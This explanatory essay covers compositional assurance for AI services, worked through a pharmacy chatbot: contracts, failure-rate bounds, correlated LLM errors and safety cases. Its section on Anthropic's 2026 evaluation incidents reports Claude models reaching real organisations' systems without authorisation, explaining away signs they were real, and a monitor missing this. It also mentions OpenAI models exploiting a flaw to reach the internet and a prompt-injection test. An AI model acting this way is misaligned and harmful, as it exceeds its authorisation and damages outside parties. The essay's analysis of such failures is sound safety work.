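Three programs that run side by side, with 1,000 possible states each, can have a billion states together, too many to check one by one. With assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer instead checks each program alone, against a short description of what the others may do. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) credits the method to the computer scientists Cliff Jones, in 1983, and Amir Pnueli, in 1984.

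Benveniste and colleagues gave a widely used definition in 2018. As Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) present it in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, a contract is a triple (V, A, G). V lists the quantities that the contract is about, A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. If M stands for everything a component can do, and Ā for every case in which the assumption is false, the component satisfies the contract when:

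M ⊆ G ∪ Ā

The component must keep its guarantee whenever the assumption is true. If the assumption is false, the component can do anything without breaking the contract.

The ibuprofen warning went missing this way. Both suppliers kept their promises, but B's depended on the unstated assumption that C's passages were complete. If the suppliers had written the contracts down, E could have seen that "five relevant passages" does not imply "complete passages".

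Xiao and colleagues call a contract consistent if some component could satisfy it, and compatible if some surroundings could make its assumption true. A contract that fails either test is useless from the start. For example, if B's contract assumed that C would fit every leaflet into 50 words, it would be incompatible, because no search tool could do that, and B's guarantee would never apply.

### Chaining the search tool and the fine-tuned model

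Suppose C and B now agree to these contracts, which apply to questions that D's router sends to B's version:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| C's tool | The question names every medicine the customer takes | The passages include every leaflet warning about combining those medicines |
| B's version | The passages include every leaflet warning that applies to the customer, and A has not changed the base model since B tested | The answer includes all those warnings and no dose above the passages' maximum |

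Write A_C and G_C for C's assumption and guarantee, and A_B and G_B for B's. The rule for chaining them is:

1. C's tool satisfies (A_C, G_C).
2. B's version satisfies (A_B, G_B).
3. Whenever A_C and G_C are true, A_B is true.
4. So whenever A_C is true, G_B is true.

Step 3 fails as it stands, because C cannot guarantee anything about A's base model. E has to carry that half of B's assumption forward, so it has two assumptions for the joined components: the question names every medicine, and A's base model is unchanged.

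To *discharge* an assumption means to show that it is true, usually by pointing to somebody else's guarantee. A could discharge the second assumption by keeping the old version available under a fixed name. Nobody can discharge the first, because a customer may ask only "Can I have ibuprofen for my back?" and forget to mention lisinopril. E can ask a follow-up question and check its own prescription records, but some customers misremember and some buy their medicines elsewhere.

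E can put the assumption into its claim, which then covers only the medicines that the customer names. Or it can ask C for a stronger guarantee, under which the passages include every ibuprofen warning whatever else the customer mentions. The second choice protects more people, but it makes the answers longer, and fewer people may read them to the end.

E can also use contracts to decide whether it can change suppliers. It can replace C's search tool with another that assumes no more and guarantees no less, and keep the rest of the argument. This relationship between the tools is called refinement.

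### Promises that wait for each other

Chaining contracts is unsafe when they form a circle. Suppose E adds a second search, and B's version writes the query for it after reading the first passages. C guarantees that its tool returns the kidney warning if the query mentions kidneys. B guarantees that its version mentions kidneys in the query if the passages do. Each guarantee supplies the other's assumption, but together they don't ensure that the warning appears. If the first passages don't mention kidneys, neither does the query, and neither does the second set of passages. The customer then never sees the warning, even though both suppliers have kept their contracts.

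Circular reasoning is sound here if one promise holds at the start without relying on the other. If C also guarantees, without relying on B, that the *first* search returns the kidney warning, then the query mentions kidneys and the second search returns the warning too. Each promise then depends only on what happened earlier. Mertens and colleagues prove both circular and one-way rules, but E must check that any circular rule it uses includes such a starting point.

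### A test environment that was not sealed

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in 2026 show what can happen when nobody checks an assumption. Before releasing a model, the company measures the model's hacking skills by asking it to attack a simulated target. It runs these tests without the safeguards that protect its released models. The company wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is safe "only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". The guarantee was that the tests would not harm outsiders, and it depended on the assumption that the test environment was sealed off.

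The models' prompts described their environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. An outside firm had built the environment, and neither company knew about the connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Anthropic eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

Anthropic listed checks that might have prevented this, such as testing every possible route to the internet before the evaluations began. Stating the assumption in the prompt did not replace those checks, and it may have made matters worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. E would make the same mistake if its template for B's version stated that the passages were complete when nobody had checked them.

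Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) contrasts the Anthropic case with an earlier one at OpenAI, where the models exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. In the OpenAI case, the component broke the assumption its own safety depended on. An assumption about a component's surroundings is reliable only to the extent that the component can't change them.

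Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, but it revised this view in September. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When Anthropic replayed the most serious incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A contract would not have counted this as a breach, because the contract's assumption was false. A company that cares what happens when that assumption is false needs a second guarantee that does not depend on it.

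### From promises to failure rates

No language model will include every warning every time, so B cannot meet the contract above. It can meet a *probabilistic* contract, which limits how often the guarantee may fail.

Mertens and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sender, a broadcast channel and a receiver. The sender's messages collide less than 10% of the time. If collisions are that rare, the channel broadcasts successfully at least 80% of the time. If broadcasts succeed that often, the receiver gets the message at least 70% of the time. So the whole system delivers at least 70% of messages. The three figures need not be multiplied, because each contract takes the previous rate as its assumption. Mertens and colleagues also show that these rules do not carry over directly to several common ways of representing uncertainty about the rates themselves.

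For E, it is simpler to use *conditional failure rates*. A component's conditional failure rate is the share of cases in which it breaks its guarantee, counting only cases in which its assumption is true. Suppose the rates are 1% for C's tool, 2% for B's version, and 0.5% for the part of E's code that shortens answers for phone screens and sometimes cuts off a warning. For 10,000 questions that meet C's assumption:

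| Step | Questions that arrive in good order | Conditional failure rate | New failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| C's tool | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| B's version | 9,900 | 2% | 198 |
| E's shortening code | 9,702 | 0.5% | 49 |

The total is 347, or 3.47%. E can get almost the same figure by adding 1%, 2% and 0.5%, which gives at most 3.5%. In general, for failure rates f₁, f₂ and f₃:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)(1 − f₃) ≤ f₁ + f₂ + f₃

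This is the **sum bound**. It holds whether or not the failures are independent, because it counts each bad answer once, at the first step that went wrong. It is an upper limit because a later step may repair an earlier failure, such as when a model supplies information from its training that the search missed.

The bound holds only if B measured its 2% on passages that are both complete and similar to those C's tool returns. Suppose B tested on tidy passages that a pharmacist had picked, while C's complete sets are long, with the warnings near the end. If B's version misses 6% of those warnings, the true bound is 7.5%, and no one could tell from the three suppliers' reports.

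A small bound also takes many tests to support. Suppose E wants at most one faulty answer in 10,000, the limit it considered for doses that are too high. It could allow each of the three steps one failure in 30,000. If the tests found no failures, E would need about 122,000 test questions for each step to have 95% confidence in the combined claim. Testing the assembled service directly would take about 30,000. Splitting a system into parts therefore doesn't by itself reduce the amount of testing. It helps when a supplier has already done the work for all its customers, which lets B make promises about services it has never seen, or when somebody can prove part of the claim instead of testing it.

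### Proving one part and testing the rest

Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, measured how much a partial proof can save. Their tool combines three kinds of evidence: tests in a simulator, proofs that a computer checks, and assumptions that the user simply declares. Its rule for joining two contracts is the sum bound, written in terms of success. If the contracts hold with probabilities of at least p₁ and p₂, both hold with a probability of at least:

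p₁ + p₂ − 1

With 99% and 98%, this gives 97%. Each figure from a test also has a confidence level, and these multiply, so two results at 99.9% confidence support a joint result at 99.8%. The multiplication assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which they would not be if B and C had both used the same faulty list of correct answers.

The main example is an automatic braking system that must keep a car from getting too close to the one ahead. Three sensors estimate the distance. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy in clear air. The third sensor, a camera with a machine-learning model, has no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings.

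When the radar and the laser are both accurate, the median must be accurate too, whatever the camera outputs, because the median is either one of their two readings or a value between them. Vin and colleagues' proof of this covered 35% of the simulated situations, and they used their whole testing budget on the other 65%.

| Example | Budget | Lower limit when testing everything | Lower limit with proofs | Confidence |
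|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 8 hours | 91.55% | 94.59% | 99.8% |
| Drone flying along a wall | 8 hours | 99.61% | 99.81% | 99.9% |

In the braking example, 15 minutes of testing with the proofs gave a stronger result than eight hours without them. Writing proofs used to take the most effort. Vin and colleagues spent a long time writing the braking system's proofs by hand, but the AI tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes. A separate program checks each proof, so it does not matter whether a person or an AI wrote it.

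The gain comes from the sensor makers' guarantees, which Vin and colleagues assumed rather than tested. They also assumed that full braking slows the car as expected at least 99% of the time. The percentages are for simulated cars and drones. If a real radar did worse than its data sheet, the 94.59% figure would no longer follow, although the proof would still be valid.

E can borrow the method by finding questions for which ordinary software determines the outcome. For example, its code could copy the leaflet's warnings word for word under every answer. Suppose this always works for the 60% of questions in which the code recognises each medicine's name, and tests show a failure rate of at most 2% for the rest. The overall failure rate is then at most 0.4 × 2%, or 0.8%, and E needs no promise from B about the 60%.

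### Three layers for an agent that acts

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the same arithmetic to language models that control machines. In their example, a carer asks a robot to visit three residents. The system has three layers, and each later layer assumes what the previous one guarantees. The first checks the robot's plan against the carer's request and the home's rules before the robot observes anything. The second checks whether the robot may act in its present surroundings, and the third controls its movements.

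They argue that at least three layers are needed, since the information for each check becomes available at a different time. The argument depends on requirements they set themselves, and E's service has nothing that moves, so its third layer would be empty. Their formulas are more widely useful. With success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the sum bound gives at least a 77% chance of a safe run. If the first layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later, the later layers may do better on what remains, say 94% and 96%. Multiplying the conditional rates then gives 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or 85.7%.

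All these inputs are illustrative, and they are not quite consistent with each other. An exact formula in the same paper, which uses the rates at which layers fail together, gives 82.6% for the same robot. The paper also gives an intermediate figure of 83.0% as a lower limit, but a lower limit cannot exceed the exact value. E should use the plain sum or the product of conditional rates.

Bensalem and colleagues describe two obstacles to real certificates. First, when a supplier replaces the language model, the contracts keep their form but somebody has to measure every rate again. Second, the steps of an agent's run depend on one another, so statistical methods that assume independent trials don't apply. This dependence is less of a problem for E, which can sample questions from different customers.

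### Guarantees narrow enough to check

B can have a contract even though learned components have no full specification, because a contract does not have to describe everything that makes an answer good. For example, "No dose above the leaflet's maximum" is a narrow property that a program can largely check. The braking example needed no contract for the camera at all.

Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent, a tool that checks an AI agent's calls to other software, to test how much narrow guarantees can achieve. A contract might allow a refund only after an approval and only up to $42. ContrAgent turns each contract into a small automaton, a program that moves between a fixed set of states as the agent acts, and blocks any call that would break the guarantee. It reports separately when the agent's surroundings have broken the contract's assumption, for instance when an approval service returns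 invalid data, and this distinction would have helped B and C.

The experiment used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash on 40 tasks in each of seven customer-service settings. Success is the share of permitted tasks that the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that the system blocked.

| Method | Success | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
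| A second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

With a weaker model, safety under the prompt fell from 94% to 45%, while safety under ContrAgent stayed at 98%. Because the guarantee comes from the checker, it still holds when the model changes, as E would want when A updates its model. Xiao and Liu work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of the company's software, so an outside replication would be useful.

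In a test with malicious instructions hidden in emails and search results, ContrAgent cut the success rate of attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for example because the harm was in the text of the reply. The rest used tool calls with values that looked legitimate. In a test of recorded conversations, the cases it missed depended on meaning rather than procedure. Xiao and colleagues describe their work as only a first step towards composing contracts for agents, so ContrAgent gives E reliable checks but no bound for a whole service.

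For E, a contract can require the answer to contain the kidney warning, but an answer that quotes the warning and then calls it nothing to worry about would still pass. The 3.5% is therefore an upper bound on how often the written guarantees are breached, and the share of answers that could hurt somebody may be higher.

### Two checks on the same answer

E can also reduce the number of faulty answers by adding checks at the end. Suppose it runs two, each of which misses 5% of faulty answers, and withholds an answer if either check flags it. A faulty answer then reaches the customer only if both miss it:

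P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

If the checks are independent, the second misses 5% of what the first missed, so both miss 5% × 5%, or 0.25%, of faulty answers. If the second misses 40% of what the first missed, both miss 2%. In the worst case, the second misses everything the first missed, and both miss 5%, as if E had only one check. The table applies these rates to the 350 faulty answers in 10,000 that the sum bound allows, assuming the checks do as well on those as they did in testing.

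| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | Both miss | Faulty answers that reach customers, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 0.25% | 0.9 |
| 40% | 2% | 7 |
| 100% (worst case) | 5% | 17.5 |

E meets its limit of one in 10,000 only in the first row.

Shared failures have the opposite effect on steps in a chain. If two steps fail on the same question, the service gives one bad answer instead of two, so the sum bound overestimates the failure rate. Bensalem and colleagues note that layers built on the same language model may fail together, and that their bounds remain valid in that case. By contrast, sharing a model between E's two checks could multiply the number of faulty answers that get through.

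Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several components fail for the same reason. Anthropic found an example when it checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the 2026 incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but one monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident. That reasoning described the environment as a simulation and the monitor accepted the description, so the false belief behind the model's failure would also have caused the monitor to fail.

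### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The classic experiment on independence tested ordinary software. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. The method relies on the versions failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 versions that programmers had written independently from one set of requirements. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each version went through a million automated tests, and many of the versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson concluded that the assumption of independence was false, at least for this program.

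Supporters of N-version programming objected. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* states that the experiment tested one hypothesis, that the versions fail independently. Several versions can still be more reliable than one. The experiment shows only that we can't calculate the improvement by multiplying their failure rates. The question is topical again because language models have made it cheap to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes.

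The 27 programmers at least worked separately. Two language models may share training data, a base model or a developer.

### Errors that language models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one public set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, where random choice would give 33%. On another set, which also recorded how the models were built, they did so 42% of the time, where random choice would give 13%. In this second set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also picked the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies.

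These figures are not the 40% in E's table. They show how often two models give the *same* wrong answer once both are wrong, whereas E needs to know how often the second is wrong when the first is. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, comes closer. Nine models from seven developers judged how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.391 on a scale where 0 means no relation. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes for k judges:

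k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items; if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. On a second dataset, the best model was right 84.2% of the time and the majority vote 77.7%. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people, and people often disagree about such sentences, so some of the shared errors may be defensible minority opinions.

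Kohli's correlation (φ = 0.391) allows a rough estimate for E. If two checks each miss a share p of faulty answers, the second misses a share p + φ(1 − p) of those the first missed. With p = 5%, that share is 42%, so both checks miss 2.1% of faulty answers. This suggests that the middle row of E's table is more realistic than the first, though a sentence-judging task may be a poor guide to dose checks.

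Other subjects show the same pattern:

- **Law.** In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, against 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time.
- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

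Buying the second check from a different company helps only a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 between families on a mix of tasks. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

Chen also shows that measuring pairs is not enough once there are three or more checks. Suppose each of three filters misses 40 of 1,000 faulty answers, and every pair shares ten misses. If all the pairs share the same ten, then ten faulty answers get past all three filters. If each pair shares a different ten, no faulty answer gets past all three. The figures for single filters and for pairs are the same in both cases.

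Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, and a few errors in the answer key would inflate the measured rate, since they would count against every model at once. But no vote or router that picks one of the models' answers could get those 17 right.

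With only two checks, E can count the overlap directly. If the first check misses 50 of 1,000 faulty answers and the second misses 20 of those 50, the overlap is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 26% to 55%. The two checks together therefore miss between 1.3% and 2.7% of faulty answers, which rules out independence.

E can lower the overlap by making the second check work differently from the first. If the first is a language model built on A's base model, as B's version is, the second could be a few lines of ordinary code that find each dose in the answer and compare it with a table of maximum doses. The two checks are unlikely to misread an answer for the same reason. But if E fills the table from C's leaflets, a wrong maximum in a leaflet will cause errors in both B's version and the code. To avoid this, E would have to take the table from a source that C does not use.

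## Building an assurance case for the whole from cases for the parts

E now has its suppliers' failure rates, a set of contracts and its own tests of the service. A regulator given only these documents could not tell which one supports which part of E's claim, or whether together they are enough. An assurance case sets out the reasoning that connects the documents to the claim, so that somebody else can check it.

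Safety engineers have written such cases for decades, usually calling them "safety cases". *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil companies and the railways followed after disasters of their own. The paper also reports that critics find little robust evidence that regulating by safety case works, and that writing the case can turn into paperwork. The review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft drew attention to that danger. So E should write a case to expose gaps in its reasoning, and should not expect the document itself to make anyone safer.

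### From a top claim down to the evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument as the reasoning that links a claim to its evidence. Whoever writes a safety case starts with a top claim and splits it into sub-claims until each is small enough for a piece of evidence to support. Claims also need a context, the conditions under which they apply.

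A small case about the ibuprofen warning might look like this:

- **Top claim:** The answer includes the leaflet's kidney warning.
- **Context:** The customer asks about ibuprofen and mentions lisinopril, and the component versions are those of 1 March.
- **Argument:** The customer sees the warning if the search finds it, the model repeats it and E's code displays it.
- **Sub-claim 1:** C's tool returns the warning. *Evidence:* C's search tests.
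- **Sub-claim 2:** B's version repeats every warning in its passages. *Evidence:* B's tests, run with C's passages.
- **Sub-claim 3:** E's code displays the whole answer. *Evidence:* E's software tests.

All three sub-claims can be true while the top claim is false, because D's router may send the question to A's model, which no sub-claim covers. E can close the gap by adding a fourth sub-claim that the router sends every such question to B's version.

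Gaps like this are in the argument, so more evidence for the existing sub-claims would not reveal them. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends a dialectical examination, in which people try to defeat the case. E could ask a pharmacist and an engineer to look for any situation in which every sub-claim holds and the customer still misses the warning. Habli and colleagues also attach separate "confidence arguments" to the links they consider critical, for instance to justify believing that a list of hazards is complete.

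### Citing a claim from another firm's case

Each supplier can write a case for its own component, and E can cite the claims it needs. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing safety arguments, a cited claim is an "away goal". E's case includes the claim and a reference to C's case, which contains the argument and evidence. C can then improve its tests or reorganise its argument without E rewriting anything, as long as C still supports the same claim in the same context.

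Two mistakes are easy to make when E's case cites a claim from C's case. The claim may not be the one E needs. For example, E may need C to return every warning, while C's case claims only that C returns relevant passages. The contexts may also differ. C may have been tested on questions that name one medicine, while E's case concerns questions that name two.

Like contracts, assurance cases can also be circular. If A assumes in its case that E will filter dangerous answers, and E cites A's safety training as the reason it needs only a light filter, neither firm has evidence that the combination is adequate.

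### Reuse rules for cars and aircraft

Carmakers and their suppliers faced the same problem before AI companies did. A chipmaker wants to sell one microcontroller for many cars, most of which nobody has designed yet, but safety depends on what the chip controls. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, lets the chipmaker develop it as a **safety element out of context**. The process has these steps:

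1. The supplier assumes what safety requirements a future car will place on the part, and what the rest of the car will do. It might assume that a separate circuit restarts the chip within ten milliseconds if it freezes.
2. The supplier develops and tests the part against those assumed requirements, and writes the assumptions down for customers.
3. The carmaker compares each assumption with the actual car.
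4. If one is false, the carmaker or the supplier changes something, and they work out which of the supplier's results the change affects.

The supplier's work counts towards the car's safety case only after step 3. Until then, the supplier has shown only that the part would be suitable for a hypothetical car.

In aviation, a regulator must also approve the software, and US aircraft makers once had no convenient way to reuse approval for software that was only part of a system. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) gives the example of Honeywell, which could not get separate approval for an operating system because approvals were tied to aircraft functions and their associated hardware. Developers had to resubmit their evidence for each new system, or trace it back to an earlier approval and defend it again.

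The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) offered an alternative in *Reusable Software Components* (2004), which it still lists as active guidance. The developer submits the component as part of a real project, and the FAA can "accept" it. Later projects can then claim full or partial credit towards the required software objectives, and the integrator completes the rest. The guidance's contents list includes the data that the developer must supply to the integrator, the acceptance letter and later changes to the component. The FAA's *AC 20-170* (2010), on aircraft computers that run several functions, takes the same approach and has a section on the data a component developer must supply to the integrator.

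According to Aviation Today, an integrator can take credit for the original work without having to see it, provided the data and code have not changed. That would suit E, since A and B want to keep their work private. But the rule works because a regulator has examined the evidence and the software stays the same. The table compares what the two industries require with what E is likely to receive.

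| Requirement | Industry | What an AI supplier usually offers |
|---|---|---|
| Written assumptions about the surroundings | Cars | General advice on use, rarely specific enough to check |
| The integrator confirms each assumption | Cars | Little for the integrator to confirm |
| Records of which objectives the component meets fully or partly | Aviation | Benchmark scores, with no list of the work left for E |
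| Unchanged code and data | Aviation | Versions that the supplier can alter or withdraw |
| Acceptance by a body that has seen the evidence | Aviation | The supplier's own report |

B could meet the first requirement in an afternoon by stating that its results assume complete passages, E's template and an unchanged base model. The last two are harder to meet, because B does not control A's servers and may have no regulator to approach.

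### Working down from the harm

Habli and colleagues work from the whole system towards the parts. Their BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has linked modules:

- The **ethics module** covers who benefits, who bears the risk and whether that is fair.
- The **system module** covers the hazards of the whole system in its setting, and the controls on them.
- The **purpose-specific model module** covers a model trained or adapted for one task, including its data.
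- The **general-purpose model module** covers the capabilities of a model such as A's, and the safeguards built around it.

In E's case, B's version belongs in the purpose-specific module. Habli and colleagues suggest that this module could also justify the use of retrieval, so C's tool would go there too. D's router and E's own code fit in the system module.

One of their examples shows how a hazard identified for the whole system can lead to a change in one part. A model recommended drug doses for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Suddenly changing the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can injure the patient. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, while clinicians had made one in 3% of the same cases. The researchers changed the information the model received and added a penalty for large changes to its training. After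 retraining, the model recommended large changes in 8% of cases. The researchers would not have known to look for this problem from average accuracy alone.

For E, the same method would begin with the hazard "a customer takes ibuprofen without learning that it may strain the kidneys". E would then ask how each component could contribute to it, which would naturally lead to examining C's passage length. Someone who began with C's own test results would have had no reason to ask about passage length. The method still depends on somebody thinking of the hazard and on having influence over the parts. The sepsis researchers could retrain their model, but E can only write a requirement and persuade B to accept it.

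The assurance case for the general-purpose module is the least settled. Habli and colleagues note that safety arguments for such models are at an early stage and have not yet had independent scrutiny. If A does not know that pharmacies use its model, it cannot claim that the model is safe for them. It can make claims about what the model can do and leave E to argue about the consequences.

### Claims that software can combine

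E's suppliers may release new versions every few weeks, which is too often for E to rewrite a long document by hand. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, AAAI 2026) proposes a method, the Composable Assurance Framework, for writing claims in a form that software can check and combine.

Each claim has six fields: a property, a description, a metric, a value, the evidence and the context. For C's tool, the property might be recall, the metric might be the share of relevant passages that appear in the first five results, and the value might be 0.93. The evidence field holds a link to the test logs and a hash of the component, so the claim applies only to that file. Three rules then produce new claims from old ones.

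**Propagation** applies when somebody transforms a component. If F is a claim about the old component and T is the transformation, the claim about the new one is:

F′ = f_prop(F, T)

The property itself may have to change. A dataset either contains personal information or it doesn't. A model trained on data might memorise some of it, so the corresponding claim about the model is a measure of how well it resists memorising.

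**Aggregation** combines claims about several components:

F′ = f_agg({F₁, …, Fₙ}, T)

Zhao's example is a pair of voting models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6. A cautious rule gives the pair the lower score, 0.6.

In a **dependency**, one claim relies on others. In Zhao's example, a chatbot counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and its search tool has high recall.

A case study covers a retrieval chatbot from its documents to live use. Zhao describes the study as a proof of concept, and its numbers are illustrative.

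| Stage | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Merge 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate with 2,000 that are 80% accurate | Average weighted by number of documents | 92% accurate |
| Train the search model | Error measure below 0.05 for the last ten passes through the data | Passed, at 0.042 |
| Monitor 1,000 live answers | Factual errors must stay below 3% | Errors rise from 2% to 5%, which triggers an alert and a return to the previous version |

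The arithmetic is right, but some of the rules need better justification. The 92% is the accuracy of all the documents, not of those retrieved for customers' questions. If half the retrieved documents came from the new batch, the accuracy of what the model reads would be 87.5%. At the last stage, going back to the previous version might not help. Zhao suggests that errors rose because users had begun asking about topics that the documents covered poorly, and the previous version would face the same questions.

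The lowest-score rule is also less conservative than it looks. Suppose three models answer ten questions and each gets six right. They all get the same four right, and on each of the other six questions only one model is right. A majority vote gets four right, but the rule would give the group a score of 0.6.

The missing warning is a test of whether the rules can represent an interaction. C's leaflets are accurate, and its recall is high if the testers counted only the passage with the dose as relevant. Both conditions for truthfulness are then met, but the customer still gets no warning. In Zhao's formula, the two conditions are only necessary for truthfulness, yet the sample program treats them as sufficient.

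The notation could express the interaction, because f_agg can be any function. E could write a rule under which warnings are complete if C's passages are long, or the router picks A's model, or B's version adds what the passages omit. But, as with Spera's rules, somebody has to know about the interaction before E can write the rule.

The framework saves time by rechecking only claims that depend on a changed component. When C shortens its passages, the claims about B's version stay valid, since B's version does not depend on C's tool. The software would recalculate the claims about the whole service using B's old score and C's new one, so only a fresh test of the assembled service would reveal the missing warning. Even the live monitor could miss it if it checked only for false statements, because an answer can omit a warning even if every statement in it is true.

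E could still use the framework to keep records current, since the hashes would show which test results belong to which version. For matters that no metric captures, Zhao suggests that the software refuse to release a new version until an expert has signed a review, which a pharmacist could do for E.

### Patterns that save E from starting afresh

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and derived reusable patterns, each with a typical top claim, a kind of argument and suitable evidence. The table applies them to the pharmacy service.

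| Pattern | Use | A claim E might make |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Testers keep finding new hazards | The service is safe for listed medicines under the present controls, including those added after the missing warning |
| Marginal risk | Nobody has a reliable set of correct answers | The service omits warnings no more often than E's telephone pharmacists |
| Continuous evolution | Components keep changing | The service remains acceptably safe after A's latest update |
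| Thresholds | A regulator or the company has set limits | At most one answer in 10,000 gives too high a dose |

Their case study uses the marginal-risk pattern. Two people normally score each bid for a government contract, and a pilot system replaced one of them with a language model. No bid has a definitively correct score, so the claim is that a person and the model together do at least as well as two people. Such a comparison is only as reassuring as the standard it uses. If E's telephone pharmacists omitted a warning in 2% of calls, a service that was "no worse" could omit it in 200 of every 10,000 calls.

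Some of the sample arguments would fail for E. In one, a system counts as safe because each of its layers meets its own criteria. E's missing warning shows that this doesn't follow unless the criteria cover how the layers affect one another. In another, a medical tool counts as safe because it shares its core with a tool that hospitals have used for two years and only the interface is new. But a new interface can cut off a warning, as E's code for phone screens sometimes does. E can use patterns as reminders of what a case should contain, but it still has to check whether each argument is valid for its own service.

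Lee and colleagues also recognise that outside companies may change a model without the system owner's control. Their continuous-evolution pattern assumes that the owner can compare the old and new versions, which E can do only if A announces the change or E detects it.

### Guarding a part that nobody has to trust

So far, E has needed to know a lot about its suppliers' components. *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes treating AI components as "untrusted black boxes" and checking them from outside with something simpler.

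Their earlier report explains why. If engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run another n hours without failure is about even. Airliners are allowed at most about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and testing a single system for that long would take about 115,000 years. Engineers therefore also rely on understanding the design. If they are 95% confident that it contains no faults, n hours without failure support confidence in about 10n more.

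Nobody understands a large language model well enough to have that prior confidence in it, but engineers can have such confidence in a short program that compares a dose with a maximum. If the model's output must pass through the program before it reaches the customer, much of the case can rest on the program. Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers did much the same for ordinary software "of uncertain pedigree", bought from suppliers whose methods they could not examine.

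Their clearest example is a drone that an AI system flies inside a permitted area. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and conventional controls take over if it starts to leave. The engineers need to know almost nothing about the AI to claim that the drone will stay inside.

A simple guard works when the boundary is easy to check. But a self-driving car must avoid pedestrians, and its guard has to recognise a pedestrian first, which usually takes more AI. Simple guards can be too crude. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective at preventing rear-end collisions, but not at all effective against sideways collisions at intersections.

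Text raises the same difficulty. A program can find "800 mg" in an answer, but it can't reliably tell whether a reassuring sentence plays down the kidney warning. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that, for general uses of language models, it is "not easy to specify correctness, nor to check for it". A second language model could judge the sentence, but it may make the same errors as the first. A pharmacist could read every answer, but people who supervise automated systems tend either to ignore them or to trust them completely.

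Sometimes the designer can change the task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running a driverless shuttle bus on its own track, so that it no longer needs to recognise pedestrians. Similarly, E can have customers select their medicines from a menu. Its code then receives the exact name of each drug and does not have to interpret "my water tablets".

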